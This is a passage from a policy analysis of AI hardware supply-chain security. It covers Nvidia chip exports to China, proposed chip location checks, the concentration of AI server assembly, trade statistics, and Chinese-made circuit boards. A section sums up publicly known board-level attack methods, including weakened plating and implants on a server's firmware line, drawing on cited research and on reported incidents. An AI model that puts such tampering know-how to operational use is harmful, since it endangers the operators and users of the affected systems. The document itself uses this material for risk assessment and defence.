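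This time Beijing was holding up the trade. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August, and each company had to keep most of the chips it was allowed to buy outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) adds that officials had reportedly offered limited permits for training models and wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models.

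On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Fear of dependence explains the import limits better than fear of backdoors does. If a hidden command could reach an H200, keeping the chip in a foreign data center would do little to protect a Chinese company's model, but it would protect sales of Chinese chips at home. The preference for domestic chips in inference makes more sense as a precaution, because a remote shutdown would interrupt services in use, whereas a training run could resume from a checkpoint.

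Chinese technology companies seem more worried about shortages than about backdoors. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia model. By the end of October, a server with eight H200 accelerators cost about three times as much in mainland China as it had a year earlier. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst as saying that Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. The Chinese foundry SMIC has almost no spare capacity, so Beijing can't exclude Nvidia completely without slowing its own AI companies.

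### How far the two cases match

| Argument | Against Chinese vendors | Against American vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | The intelligence law requires every organization to assist | US surveillance law requires many service providers to assist, and a bill would require checks on where exported chips are |
| Past conduct | Officials describe a malicious Huawei update in Australia | Leaked documents describe the NSA intercepting exported equipment |
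| Lack of transparency | Huawei took years to supply complete source code to British inspectors | Nvidia keeps most of its accelerators' firmware secret |
| Industrial interest | Washington wants more American factories | Beijing wants customers for Chinese chips |

For a foreign buyer, the legal arguments against American and Chinese hardware are roughly equal, although an American company can resist its government more openly. The American bill that China can cite is more specific than Article 7 of China's own intelligence law because it is about AI chips. But the bill is public, and American companies have lobbied against it. If Beijing wanted a similar function in Huawei's chips, there might be no public text for foreigners to cite.

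China's evidence of past conduct is better documented, because it includes the files that Edward Snowden leaked, while the Australian story depends mainly on officials' accounts. In a more recent example involving AI servers, SiliconANGLE (2025) relays a report that US authorities secretly placed location trackers in some shipments to catch smugglers. In one case the trackers were in the packaging of Dell servers with Nvidia chips, and in another they were inside the servers themselves. A location tracker is far less dangerous than altered firmware, but a Chinese buyer who found one would reasonably wonder what else was there. Neither example shows that the vendor cooperated, so they are better grounds for distrusting the US government and the delivery route than for distrusting Nvidia.

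The US government usually explains its bans more fully than the Chinese government does. The Commerce Department published its reasons for banning Kaspersky, and the FCC publishes its orders and defends them in court. China gave Micron's customers little more than a short statement. But the US government can say just as little, as Acronis's customers found.

Industrial interests make both governments' security claims less credible, but China gives up more by acting on its claims. American carriers could replace Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, while Chinese developers have no domestic chip that fully matches the H200 for training. Beijing may accept this loss because it takes the security risk seriously, or only because it wants to end its dependence sooner. That dependence is a real danger for China even if Nvidia's chips are secure, because the United States can cut off supply without a kill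 switch. It cut ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018 and has stopped Nvidia's sales to China more than once.

### Location checks and the promise of no hidden functions

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, alarmed Beijing. The bill is meant to catch smugglers who move advanced chips to China through other countries. Negotiators were still considering it for the annual defense bill in mid-November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

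The best-known method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown research center, favors a central system of this kind, backed by physical inspections. It concludes that the system would be affordable and generate leads, but that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

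Supporters say a location check differs from a backdoor. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the delay method needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature. In December 2025, Nvidia itself announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let Commerce choose on-site audits, which require no change to the chip.

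Critics worry that the bill could lead to further controls. CPO Magazine notes that it also allowed for other, unspecified mechanisms if the commerce secretary approved them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that regulators could one day combine location data with on-chip controls to lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Tech Policy Press published a more practical objection, that knowing where a chip is helps little without knowing who is using it. A server in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a customer with ties to China.

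Nvidia's reported private statements have weakened its position. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator had some basis for calling the tracking technology mature, but that doesn't show that Nvidia secretly added it to its chips.

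A location check that Nvidia disclosed and documented would not be tampering, and Nvidia could still truthfully say that its chips had no hidden functions. Customers would find this harder to believe, though, because they would have to accept a function that serves the US government, runs on firmware they can't read and may change with the next update. The check would also need a network path to an outside server, which the operator of an isolated cluster would otherwise avoid. If Nvidia put the same function in every chip to save money, American clusters would have it too.

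The damage to trust would be smallest if outsiders could examine the code and the chip could answer a challenge but not accept commands. Foster's other idea, to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, doesn't allow for that compromise, because a chip that needs a foreign government's permission to run has a kill switch, even if Congress announces it in advance.

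## Who assembles AI servers, and where

Three Taiwanese contract manufacturers, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of the largest AI systems, and none of the American restrictions described so far names them. The biggest, Foxconn (formally Hon Hai Precision Industry), has roughly 40 percent of the world's AI server market, according to Brown's *Taiwan AI Servers* (2026). Its chairman, Young Liu, thinks it can reach 50 percent, and its factories have no free capacity through 2028, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*.

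The 40 percent figure comes from the company and is hard to check, because "AI server" can mean a machine with one accelerator or a tray in a rack of 72. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (April 2026) forecasts that the industry will ship more than two million AI servers in 2026. A company that builds the most expensive racks will have a larger share of revenue than of units shipped.

Counting Nvidia's rack systems makes more sense for frontier clusters. The Taiwanese broker KGI estimates that 25,000 of these shipped in 2025 and that 65,000 to 70,000 will ship in 2026. KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand* (2026) puts the combined share of Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron at 80 to 90 percent. Customs statistics can't confirm that share because they record countries, not companies. KGI recommends the stock of all three, so its growth forecasts may be optimistic, but it has less reason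 to exaggerate their combined share. The estimate also fits Chu and colleagues' finding that only these three can automate the assembly of Nvidia's newest trays.

The brand on a rack is a poor guide to who built it. According to Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*, a report from the research firm IDC, the contract manufacturers' direct sales to data center operators fell from 64.1 percent of the world's server revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 50.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Dell's share rose from 6.3 to 16.5 percent. Much of the change is probably in which company sells the servers rather than which company builds them, since KGI lists Dell among the major customers for the Nvidia racks that the three assemblers build.

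### Custom chips and Chinese-owned companies

Amazon and Google also run clusters on accelerators they designed themselves, and a somewhat different group of companies assembles those servers. Inventec and Wiwynn, both Taiwanese, concentrate on servers with custom chips, according to TrendForce's March bulletin. KGI expects Wiwynn to benefit most from Amazon's orders, and Foxconn and Quanta from Google's. Wiwynn is also the main assembler of a new rack that uses AMD's accelerators and is built mostly for Meta.

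KGI forecasts 40,000 to 50,000 racks with Amazon's latest chip in 2026 and expects racks with Google's to pass 70,000. Together these would outnumber Nvidia's racks, yet TrendForce puts graphics processors, the accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell, at more than 70 percent of the AI server market. Racks differ so much in size and power that counting them is a poor way to compare Amazon's and Google's chips with graphics processors.

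This second group gives a buyer fewer additional choices than the number of companies in it, because Foxconn and Quanta belong to both groups and Wiwynn is a subsidiary of Wistron.

According to Seminara and Fernandez, two Chinese-owned companies, Lenovo and Inspur's server company, had 4.6 percent and 3.3 percent of the world's server revenue in early 2026. Those shares include ordinary servers as well as AI servers.

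Foxconn is headquartered in Taiwan, but it runs much of its server business through Foxconn Industrial Internet, a subsidiary listed in Shanghai with its head office in Shenzhen. If Carlsson is right that China's intelligence law probably covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, the law could cover a plant in Mexico or Texas that this subsidiary owns. A buyer who wants to know which government has power over a Foxconn factory therefore has to find out which Foxconn company owns it.

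### What the trade figures count

Most US server imports now come from Taiwan and Mexico. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan supplied 36 percent and Mexico 34.5 percent, according to figures from the bank Banamex in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Mexico was ahead in the second quarter. Mainland China supplied 2 percent, although in 2017 it had supplied 60 percent of US computer imports. Banamex's dollar amounts don't quite match its percentages, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but the mismatch is far too small to explain China's decline.

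The available figures for Southeast Asia cover a broader category that includes other computers and peripheral equipment. Opportimes (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States imported $33.8 billion of these goods from Vietnam and $20.8 billion from Thailand, out of $251 billion in total. The table combines both sets of figures with company and bank reports on the work in each place.

| Place | Share of US computer imports, 2025 | Share of US server imports, first half of 2026 | Work done there |
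|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 34% | 36% | Design, boards, servers and racks |
| Mexico | 36% | 34.5% | Servers and racks, mostly from imported parts |
| Vietnam and Thailand | 22% | No separate figure | Many kinds of computers and parts |
| Mainland China | 8% at most | 2% | Parts for export; servers mainly for Chinese customers |
| United States | Not imported | Not imported | Boards, servers and racks at a few new plants |

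*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) uses a wider definition that covers everything needed to build and run AI infrastructure. Even under that definition, Taiwan and Mexico account for about half of US trade in these products.

Customs officers may record part of a server as a complete one. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), tracks AI hardware through three customs codes, which cover complete processing units, other units such as the large boards that carry accelerators, and parts. American and Taiwanese records both show that about $13 billion of these goods moved between the two in July 2025. But the Americans classified most of the goods as complete units, while the Taiwanese put more under each of the other two codes.

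The same hardware can also appear twice in the figures. Mexico exported $82.9 billion worth of servers in the first half of 2026, and over the preceding year about 94 percent of its server exports went to the United States, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). In the same six months Mexico imported $28.4 billion worth of servers from Taiwan, about a third of the value of its exports. Many of these imports were probably boards or nearly finished trays that workers in Mexico then completed, tested and put into racks.

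The Swiss bank UBS estimates that more than 95 percent of the inputs for computers and other electronics made in Mexico are imported, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026). An official in the state of Chihuahua told the Financial Times that Mexico could realistically hope to supply 3 to 7 percent of each server, compared with 39 percent of a car. He thought Mexico could make some electronics and cooling parts but was very unlikely to make chips.

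### The Texas factories of 2026

Import figures exclude what American plants build, which until recently was a small part of Nvidia's production. Wistron was the first of Nvidia's contract manufacturers to open a US mass-production plant, in Fort Worth on July 21, 2026 (Lee, *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*, 2026). It had acquired the site only in April 2025 (Wu and Wu, *Wistron opens first U.S. smart manufacturing facility*, 2026).

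Wistron's Fort Worth factory makes boards for Nvidia's current racks, soldering two accelerators and a processor onto each one, and a second line will do the same for Vera Rubin. TrendForce's *Wistron Produces First U.S.-Made GB300 Baseboard* describes the work as L6, the stage before complete servers, and quotes Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, as saying that the plant represents only about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Each rack needs 36 of these boards, so KGI's rack estimate for 2026 implies about 200,000 boards a month, and 5 percent of that is 10,000. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* says the factory's production will rise this year to tens of thousands of boards a month, which would be a larger share unless total output grows just as fast.

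Wistron's Fort Worth plant receives the chips, memory and bare boards already made. TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's wafers in Arizona, but many bare boards come from mainland China. Wistron plans to build whole systems in Fort Worth eventually. Until then, the assembled boards must go to another plant for the later stages, and some may cross into Mexico and come back.

Wiwynn's plant in Socorro, near El Paso, handles later stages of assembly, building server systems for Amazon and integrating them into racks, according to a September 2026 announcement by the two companies. Wiwynn had planned to spend $300 million on its first American plant to avoid US tariffs, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). It now puts the investment at more than $1.6 billion. Wiwynn also has assembly plants in Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia, so an Amazon rack made in Texas may well contain boards from one of those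 plants.

Foxconn has two projects in Houston. One already supplies Apple's data centers. Foxconn's subsidiary there told a US trade agency that it would make motherboards as well as AI servers, and an expansion should be complete in early 2027, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). The other project is a factory for Nvidia systems, including tray modules. Foxconn was still building its Texas and Mexico factories for Nvidia servers in mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026).

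Eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion in factory purchases and investment plans in Texas since January 2024, according to Wang (2026) in *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*. Huang says one current rack costs $4 million. At that price, and on KGI's estimate of output, the Nvidia racks built in 2026 would be worth $260 billion to $280 billion, so the Texas commitments equal about 1 percent of the value of one year's production. A company can move final assembly quickly because the factory costs little compared with the racks it produces.

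### Why so few companies do this work

If the factories are cheap, more companies might be expected to build them. Nvidia even supplies a detailed reference design for most of the rack, so a newcomer wouldn't have to invent much. But a shared design also leaves an assembler little to charge extra for. Foxconn earned NT$77.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of NT$3.02 trillion, a margin of under 3 percent. (That covers the whole company, including iPhones, though EconoTimes' *Foxconn Forecasts High Double-Digit Growth in 2027 AI Rack Shipments* (2026) reports that cloud and networking products brought in 54 percent of the revenue.)

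The bigger obstacle is the money tied up in parts. A company that finishes 500 racks a month, at $4 million each, and pays its suppliers 30 days before its customers pay would need close to $2 billion to cover the gap. Some customers buy the accelerators themselves, which reduces the sum considerably. A newcomer without such customers would need banks willing to lend it that much for a business with a 3 percent margin.

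Liquid cooling makes entry harder. Nvidia's Rubin generation is its first to be cooled entirely by liquid, and a leak can ruin a very expensive machine. For each new system, suppliers must get certification for their cold plates, the metal plates that carry liquid over the chips. In April TrendForce reported that Auras, an established cooling company, was behind on certification for Rubin.

Assemblers also have to run finished racks at full power before shipping them. Brown expects a Rubin rack to draw close to 200 kilowatts. A plant testing 50 at once would need about 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand American homes, and equipment to remove as much heat. An ordinary electronics factory has neither the power nor the cooling for this. William Lin, Wiwynn's chief executive, argues that computing, cooling, data connections and power now have to be designed together for the whole rack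 (Semicon Leaders Asia's *Wiwynn Showcases Rack-Scale AI Infrastructure and Next-Generation Data Centre Technologies* (2026)). His company sells that service, but the cooling and test requirements support his argument.

Shortages favor companies that are already large. Liu said in November that chips, memory and some other components were scarce and that demand would probably exceed supply through 2027. Brown thinks companies that secured parts early are in the best position. Foxconn planned to increase its capital spending by more than 30 percent in 2026, according to *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico* (Tu, 2026).

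The market is still open to smaller competitors. Compal, better known for building laptops, doubled its server shipments in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to double them again in the second. But it started from a small base, and a company can sell many ordinary AI servers before anyone trusts it to build racks for a frontier cluster.

### An invented example: one assembler or three

The usual remedy for concentration is to buy from several suppliers. Whether this helps against tampering depends on what the attacker wants, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

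Suppose that each assembler has a 1 percent chance of having been compromised, independently of the others, and that a compromised assembler alters every rack it builds. An operator can buy all its racks from one company or a third of them from each of three. With three companies, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent.

| Outcome | One assembler | Three assemblers |
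|---|---|---|
| At least a third of the racks altered | 1% | 2.97% |
| At least two thirds altered | 1% | 0.03% |
| All altered | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Average share of racks altered | 1% | 1% |

Buying from three companies makes it more likely that some racks are altered, but extremely unlikely that all of them are. The average share of altered racks doesn't change.

Using three assemblers instead of one helps a spy who wants to copy the model's weights. A training run spreads copies of the weights over many racks, so he needs only one good position inside the cluster, and three assemblers give him three chances to get it. A saboteur who wants to disable the whole cluster for months has a harder task, because he must compromise all three assemblers. If he compromises only one, he can still halt a training run, but the operator can disconnect the affected third of the racks and resume from the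 last checkpoint with the rest.

An operator who fears both attackers could buy from three companies and keep each company's racks in a separate cluster. If the most valuable weights stay on one cluster, the chance of theft falls back to 1 percent, and the other two clusters remain as a reserve. However, no training run can then use all the racks together.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the risks are independent. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build to the same Nvidia design, with many of the same parts and much of the same firmware. If the attacker alters a component or firmware release that all three use, splitting the order makes no difference. Splitting it between Wistron and Wiwynn may not help much even against an insider, since the two companies share an owner and probably some staff and systems.

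One advantage of the shared design for the defender is that racks from different assemblers should carry identical firmware wherever the operator has ordered the same version, so a machine that differs from the others deserves a closer look. An operator with a single supplier cannot make this comparison, but it can spend its entire inspection budget on that supplier. If that halves the supplier's risk, the chance of a compromise falls to 0.5 percent, a sixth of the chance with three assemblers that the operator barely inspects.

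### What changes when a factory moves

Moving assembly to another country gives an attacker a different set of employees to recruit. This is an improvement if the old factory was within reach of a hostile government, but new plants have to hire quickly, which makes careful vetting difficult. Wistron had created over 500 jobs in Texas by July and planned to reach 1,000 by the end of 2026. Wiwynn expects to have more than 2,500 employees in Socorro next year and 4,000 at full capacity. Wistron says its Fort Worth plant is about 60 percent automated, so fewer people handle the boards, but anyone who can change the production software matters more to security.

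Moving assembly from Taiwan to Mexico or Texas also changes which law applies to the factory, but it reduces Beijing's legal power very little. In Texas, American police can search a plant, prosecutors can charge an insider, and Chinese officials can't openly order the manager to do anything. Taiwan already offered mostly the same protections. The important move for American buyers was out of mainland China, whose share of US server imports is down to 2 percent, so that move is nearly complete. Beijing can still put informal pressure on a company with factories in mainland China, wherever it builds its servers.

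A nearby plant is easier to inspect, even if nothing else differs. A cloud company's engineers can drive to a Texas plant unannounced, watch the station that loads the firmware, and take a random server away for analysis. They could do the same in Taiwan, though at greater expense and probably less often. Being close helps only if customers send inspectors, and no law described so far requires them to.

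A rack built in Texas for a Texas data center also spends less time with freight companies. Racks from Mexico travel by road, and an economist quoted by Mexico News Daily said one trailer of servers can be worth as much as a thousand cars, so the owners have good reason to guard them. But relocating assembly shortens only the last trip. The parts still cross the Pacific, and splitting the work among Taiwan, Fort Worth and a plant in Mexico can add trips on which someone might get access to the boards.

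The parts and firmware stay the same wherever a server is assembled. A management controller that a sub-supplier altered is just as dangerous in a server built in Houston. If an attacker corrupts an official firmware release, the plants in Texas and Taiwan will both load it, and accurate origin labels won't reveal the problem. Foxconn's strategy might eventually change this. Tu's *Foxconn argues it is more than a box mover in AI hardware* (2026) reports that Liu counts vertical integration, or making more of the product in-house, among the company's core strengths. More in-house production would leave operators with fewer outside suppliers to worry about, but it would put more of each machine under one company's control.

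A war over Taiwan is a separate danger from tampering, because a blockade would stop deliveries of machines. The new plants offer less protection against this than their size suggests, since they use Taiwanese chips and boards and could not replenish their stocks. Clusters already in service would keep running, but hardware in them fails every day, and operators would soon have trouble replacing it.

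## Circuit boards and passive components made in China

A server assembled in Texas or Mexico may still depend on circuit boards from China. A printed circuit board is a stiff sheet of insulating material, with copper wiring on and inside it, that holds and connects a server's chips. A bare board is only the sheet and its wiring. Machines solder chips and other parts onto it to make an assembled board, often in a different company's factory and in another country.

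### How a factory builds a many-layered board

Board makers start with laminate, a sheet of resin-soaked glass-fiber cloth with copper foil on both sides. They coat the copper with a light-sensitive film, expose the wiring pattern onto it and dissolve the copper they don't need. They then stack several sheets with uncured resin between them, press the stack under heat, drill holes through it and plate the holes with copper to connect the layers.

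The accelerators in an AI server need more connections than this method can fit. The factory therefore adds more layers to both sides of the stack in rounds, pressing the board and then drilling tiny holes with a laser each time. The result is called a high-density interconnect (HDI) board. Victory Giant, a Chinese company, mass-produces 24-layer boards that need six such rounds, according to *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). A mistake in any round can ruin the board, so making one good sample is much easier than making thousands. Finally, the factory uses electrical probes to check that the board has every intended connection and no others.

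Most parts on an assembled board are passive components, which don't amplify signals or process data. Capacitors store a little charge and release it when a chip suddenly draws more current, which keeps the voltage steady. Resistors limit current, and some set the voltage that a power regulator delivers. Connectors join a board to cables and other boards.

### Chinese factories and Chinese owners

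China's share of the board industry depends on whether one counts factories or owners.

| What the figure counts | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World supply, by factory location | 60% | United States 4% |
| Value of world production, by factory location, 2024 | 56% | China in 2000: 8% |
| World exports | 67% | – |
| Value of world production, by owner, 2025 | 36% | – |
| HDI boards, by owner, 2024 | 33% | Taiwan 39% |

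The 60 and 4 percent figures come from a 2025 report by a congressional commission on China, which EMSNow's *U.S. China Economic & Security Review Commission Highlights the Need for American-Made* summarizes. Schild (2025), speaking for US board makers in *Testimony Before U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, had already given the 4 percent figure for the United States, so both sources may rely on the same estimate. He added that the United States makes less than 1 percent of substrates, the small, very fine boards inside chip packages. *China Reinforcing Foothold on Manufacturing Industry for PCBs* (Pereira, 2025) cites a Chinese consultancy for the 56 percent figure. The export share is an estimate by Altana, a supply-chain data company, reported in Food Logistics' *U.S. Electronics Supply Chains Dependent on Chinese Sub-Components*.

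The research firm Prismark estimates that Chinese companies account for 36 percent of world circuit board output. If they made all their boards at home, they would account for 60 to 65 percent of China's output, and foreign-owned plants, many of them Taiwanese, would make the rest. According to City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, more than 200 Taiwanese board companies set up on the mainland between 1992 and 2013 and accounted for 70 percent of the mainland's board output. That share must have fallen a long way since then.

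Even the owner's nationality can be unclear. TPCA, Taiwan's board industry association and the source of the HDI shares, counts WUS as Taiwanese. WUS has Taiwanese founders, but it is listed in Shenzhen, its main factories are on the mainland, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) presents it as a Chinese success.

WUS and Victory Giant are among the main suppliers of AI server boards. Others include Unimicron and Gold Circuit of Taiwan, ISU Petasys of South Korea and TTM of the United States. China's share of production is less certain. Traders Union's *U.S. PCB dependence on China raises AI and defense supply risks* says nearly all the boards for Nvidia and other chip companies come from China, while City News Service puts the mainland's share of the high-end market at only 8.3 percent. These figures probably cover different products. "Nearly all" looks too high, since several of the suppliers also have factories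 outside China, but a buyer of Nvidia racks should expect Chinese boards unless the seller can show otherwise.

TTM shows why a company's ownership is a poor guide to where it manufactures. It is expanding a factory in China, where a hall that was empty in March 2026 had drilling machines by May. In June it opened a US plant for military boards, but that plant won't reach full production until 2028, five years after TTM announced it.

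China's position in materials and components is more mixed. Kingboard of Hong Kong and Shengyi of Dongguan each have roughly a seventh of the world's laminate sales. But ordinary laminate absorbs too much of the signal at the speeds of an AI server, and much of the low-loss material comes from Elite Material of Taiwan, Doosan of South Korea and Panasonic of Japan. Shengyi has begun to supply some too.

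Altana found that American manufacturers depend heavily on Chinese resistors and capacitors, but Japanese and South Korean companies dominate the most demanding types. Japan's Murata has about 40 percent of the world market for multilayer ceramic capacitors, the kind placed around an accelerator, and South Korea's Samsung Electro-Mechanics has roughly a quarter. Both also make capacitors in mainland China, so a part with a Japanese or Korean brand may still have been made there.

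### Tampering with parts that have no logic

A supplier could ship capacitors that crack after months of heat, or resistors whose values drift until a regulator delivers the wrong voltage. These parts can't copy data or be triggered by a command, but their failure might crash the accelerator or, worse, cause occasional arithmetic errors. Like other sub-suppliers, though, the company would struggle to target one customer.

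A board maker can target sabotage much more precisely, because a board made for one Nvidia tray fits nothing else. It could plate some of the holes too thinly, so that the copper cracks after the board has heated and cooled many times. Engineers who cut the board open would find the thin plating, but they would have trouble telling sabotage from a bad batch.

Stealing data is harder because copper wiring only carries signals from one point to another. A factory might add a connection that switches off a firmware chip's write protection or leaves a debugging port active, which would help an intruder who has another way in. To read data and send it elsewhere, the attacker would usually also need a chip with its own logic, soldered onto the board or buried between its layers. Extra copper distorts signals on the fastest data links, so a board with a chip attached there would probably fail its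 tests. The slower wiring around the management controller is a more likely target.

Two researchers have shown that such implants can work. In December 2018 Trammell Hudson demonstrated one on the line between a server's management controller and the chip that stores its firmware. It altered data as the controller read it, making the controller run his commands. The line passed through a tiny resistor, and Hudson argued that a purpose-built chip could replace it. In 2019 Monta Elkins soldered a two-dollar chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and gained administrator access, using about $200 of equipment. Checking firmware signatures makes Hudson's attack harder, although an implant might still change settings that the signature doesn't cover.

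Hudson and Elkins both worked on finished boards. A factory that makes only bare boards never handles the chips, so it would need an accomplice at the soldering stage or a way to hide a chip inside the board. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) describes software that automatically inserts malicious circuits into board designs, so a dishonest designer could produce many variants with little effort. It also reports measurements of how the hidden circuits in a manufactured sample board affected physical signals. A factory that receives Nvidia's drawings has less freedom than a designer, because Nvidia can compare the finished board with the drawings.

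The best-known claim of a real attack comes from Bloomberg, which reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had arranged for tiny chips to be hidden on boards for Supermicro, an American server maker, and that some of the servers had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by the story. The demonstrations make the story technically believable, but nobody has publicly shown such a board in the eight years since, even though a board is much easier to keep and examine than a malicious update that deletes itself.

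Buyers can look for such changes with a method proposed in *PDNPulse* (2022), which compares the electrical behavior of an assembled board's power wiring with that of a board known to be genuine. An added or substituted part changes that behavior. The method doesn't identify the cause of a difference or show whether it was deliberate, and the paper's tests don't cover changes inside a chip. The method also requires a genuine board for reference. If a factory altered every board it made, a reference board taken from the same shipment would match the rest.

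### How a Chinese board loses its origin

US customs officers assign a product to the country where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning work that turned its parts into an article with a new name, character or use. They apply this test case by case.

In March 2026 a broker for Pegatron, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, asked about an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack that Pegatron would assemble in Mexico from Chinese, Taiwanese and Vietnamese components. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) describes the assembly process. Eighteen finished compute trays arrive from Taiwan. Workers in Mexico slide them into a rack, fill the cooling system, add the power module and network switch, connect the cables and test the machine.

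The agency ruled that the trays give the rack its character because they do the computing, and that the work in Mexico doesn't turn them into something new. The rack therefore counts as a product of Taiwan for tariffs aimed at particular countries, but it still qualifies for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement, which treats any "digital processing unit" shipped from Mexico as North American.

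The ruling accepts that the trays are Taiwanese and doesn't mention who made their bare boards. Other rulings suggest that the maker of the bare boards wouldn't matter. U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided that a motherboard assembled in the Philippines was a Philippine product, because soldering turned the separate components, including the processor, into a new article. In another case, the agency treated Gigabyte laptops as Vietnamese because the soldering was done in Vietnam, even though workers in China assembled the laptops. If a factory in Taiwan solders Nvidia's chips onto a bare board from Guangdong, the board has most likely lost its Chinese origin before it reaches Mexico or Texas.

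By this reasoning, Wistron's plant in Fort Worth probably makes American boards even if every bare board it uses is Chinese, but a Texas plant that only puts Taiwanese trays into racks probably doesn't make American racks.

The test's outcome is hard to predict for other equipment. In *The tariff classification, country of origin marking* (2024), U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that the tariffs on Chinese goods did not apply to a tape-storage rack assembled in Mexico with American servers and a Chinese switch, cabinet and tape drives, because the assembly was "complex and meaningful". But in a 2023 court case about five models of backup power unit assembled in the Philippines, mostly from Chinese parts, the court found that only one model was no longer Chinese in origin (KPMG, 2023).

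The same test affects federal purchasing. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's decision on the Neat Board Pro, an office device, appears in the official record beside its *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025). Although most of the device's components came from China, the agency found it to be Taiwanese, partly because the most important and expensive ones came from Taiwan. That may be a sensible way to apply a trade rule, but a security team learns very little from it. An operator who wants to know where a bare board came from has to ask for the name and address of the factory.

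### The Pentagon's circuit board rule

One US law, Section 841 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, does concern bare boards. As amended a year later, it forbids the Pentagon to acquire certain circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea starting January 1, 2027. In an advance notice of July 2, 2026, the Pentagon said it would focus on where bare boards are fabricated, according to *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), a Wiley Rein alert. Under that approach, a board fabricated in China would still count as Chinese after components were soldered onto it in Taiwan.

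The ban therefore depends mainly on where a plant is located. It would exclude a Taiwanese-owned plant in Kunshan as well as Chinese-owned plants nearby. It is less clear whether it would exclude a Chinese-owned plant in Thailand, because the alert says the ban also covers entities that the four countries control.

The January date matters less than it seems to, because the U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* applies the ban only to contracts signed after the Pentagon issues a final rule. An advance notice comes before even a proposed rule. Comments closed on August 31, and in mid-October the industry was still waiting for the final rule.

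The ban covers boards in devices that commonly connect to a network and that route, connect, transmit or secure data. It applies only if the board also performs a mission-critical function in a non-commercial product, or is part of a weapon, command or other military system, or of a system that the contract identifies as sensitive. Very small purchases are exempt. The Pentagon may also exempt commercial products whose suppliers meet its security standards. Crowell's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) expects this exemption but warns that its limits remain unclear. Suppliers of commercial parts may still have to trace their boards in case one ends up in a military system.

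The Pentagon can also waive the ban if no other country can supply suitable boards at a reasonable cost and the waiver creates no significant security concern. Under the plan, the contractor would have to produce detailed manufacturing records and have the boards independently tested by a trusted assembler in the United States or an allied country, or by a Pentagon laboratory. Unlike most vendor bans, the rule would therefore let a buyer use distrusted boards that pass inspection, but only when it has no good alternative.

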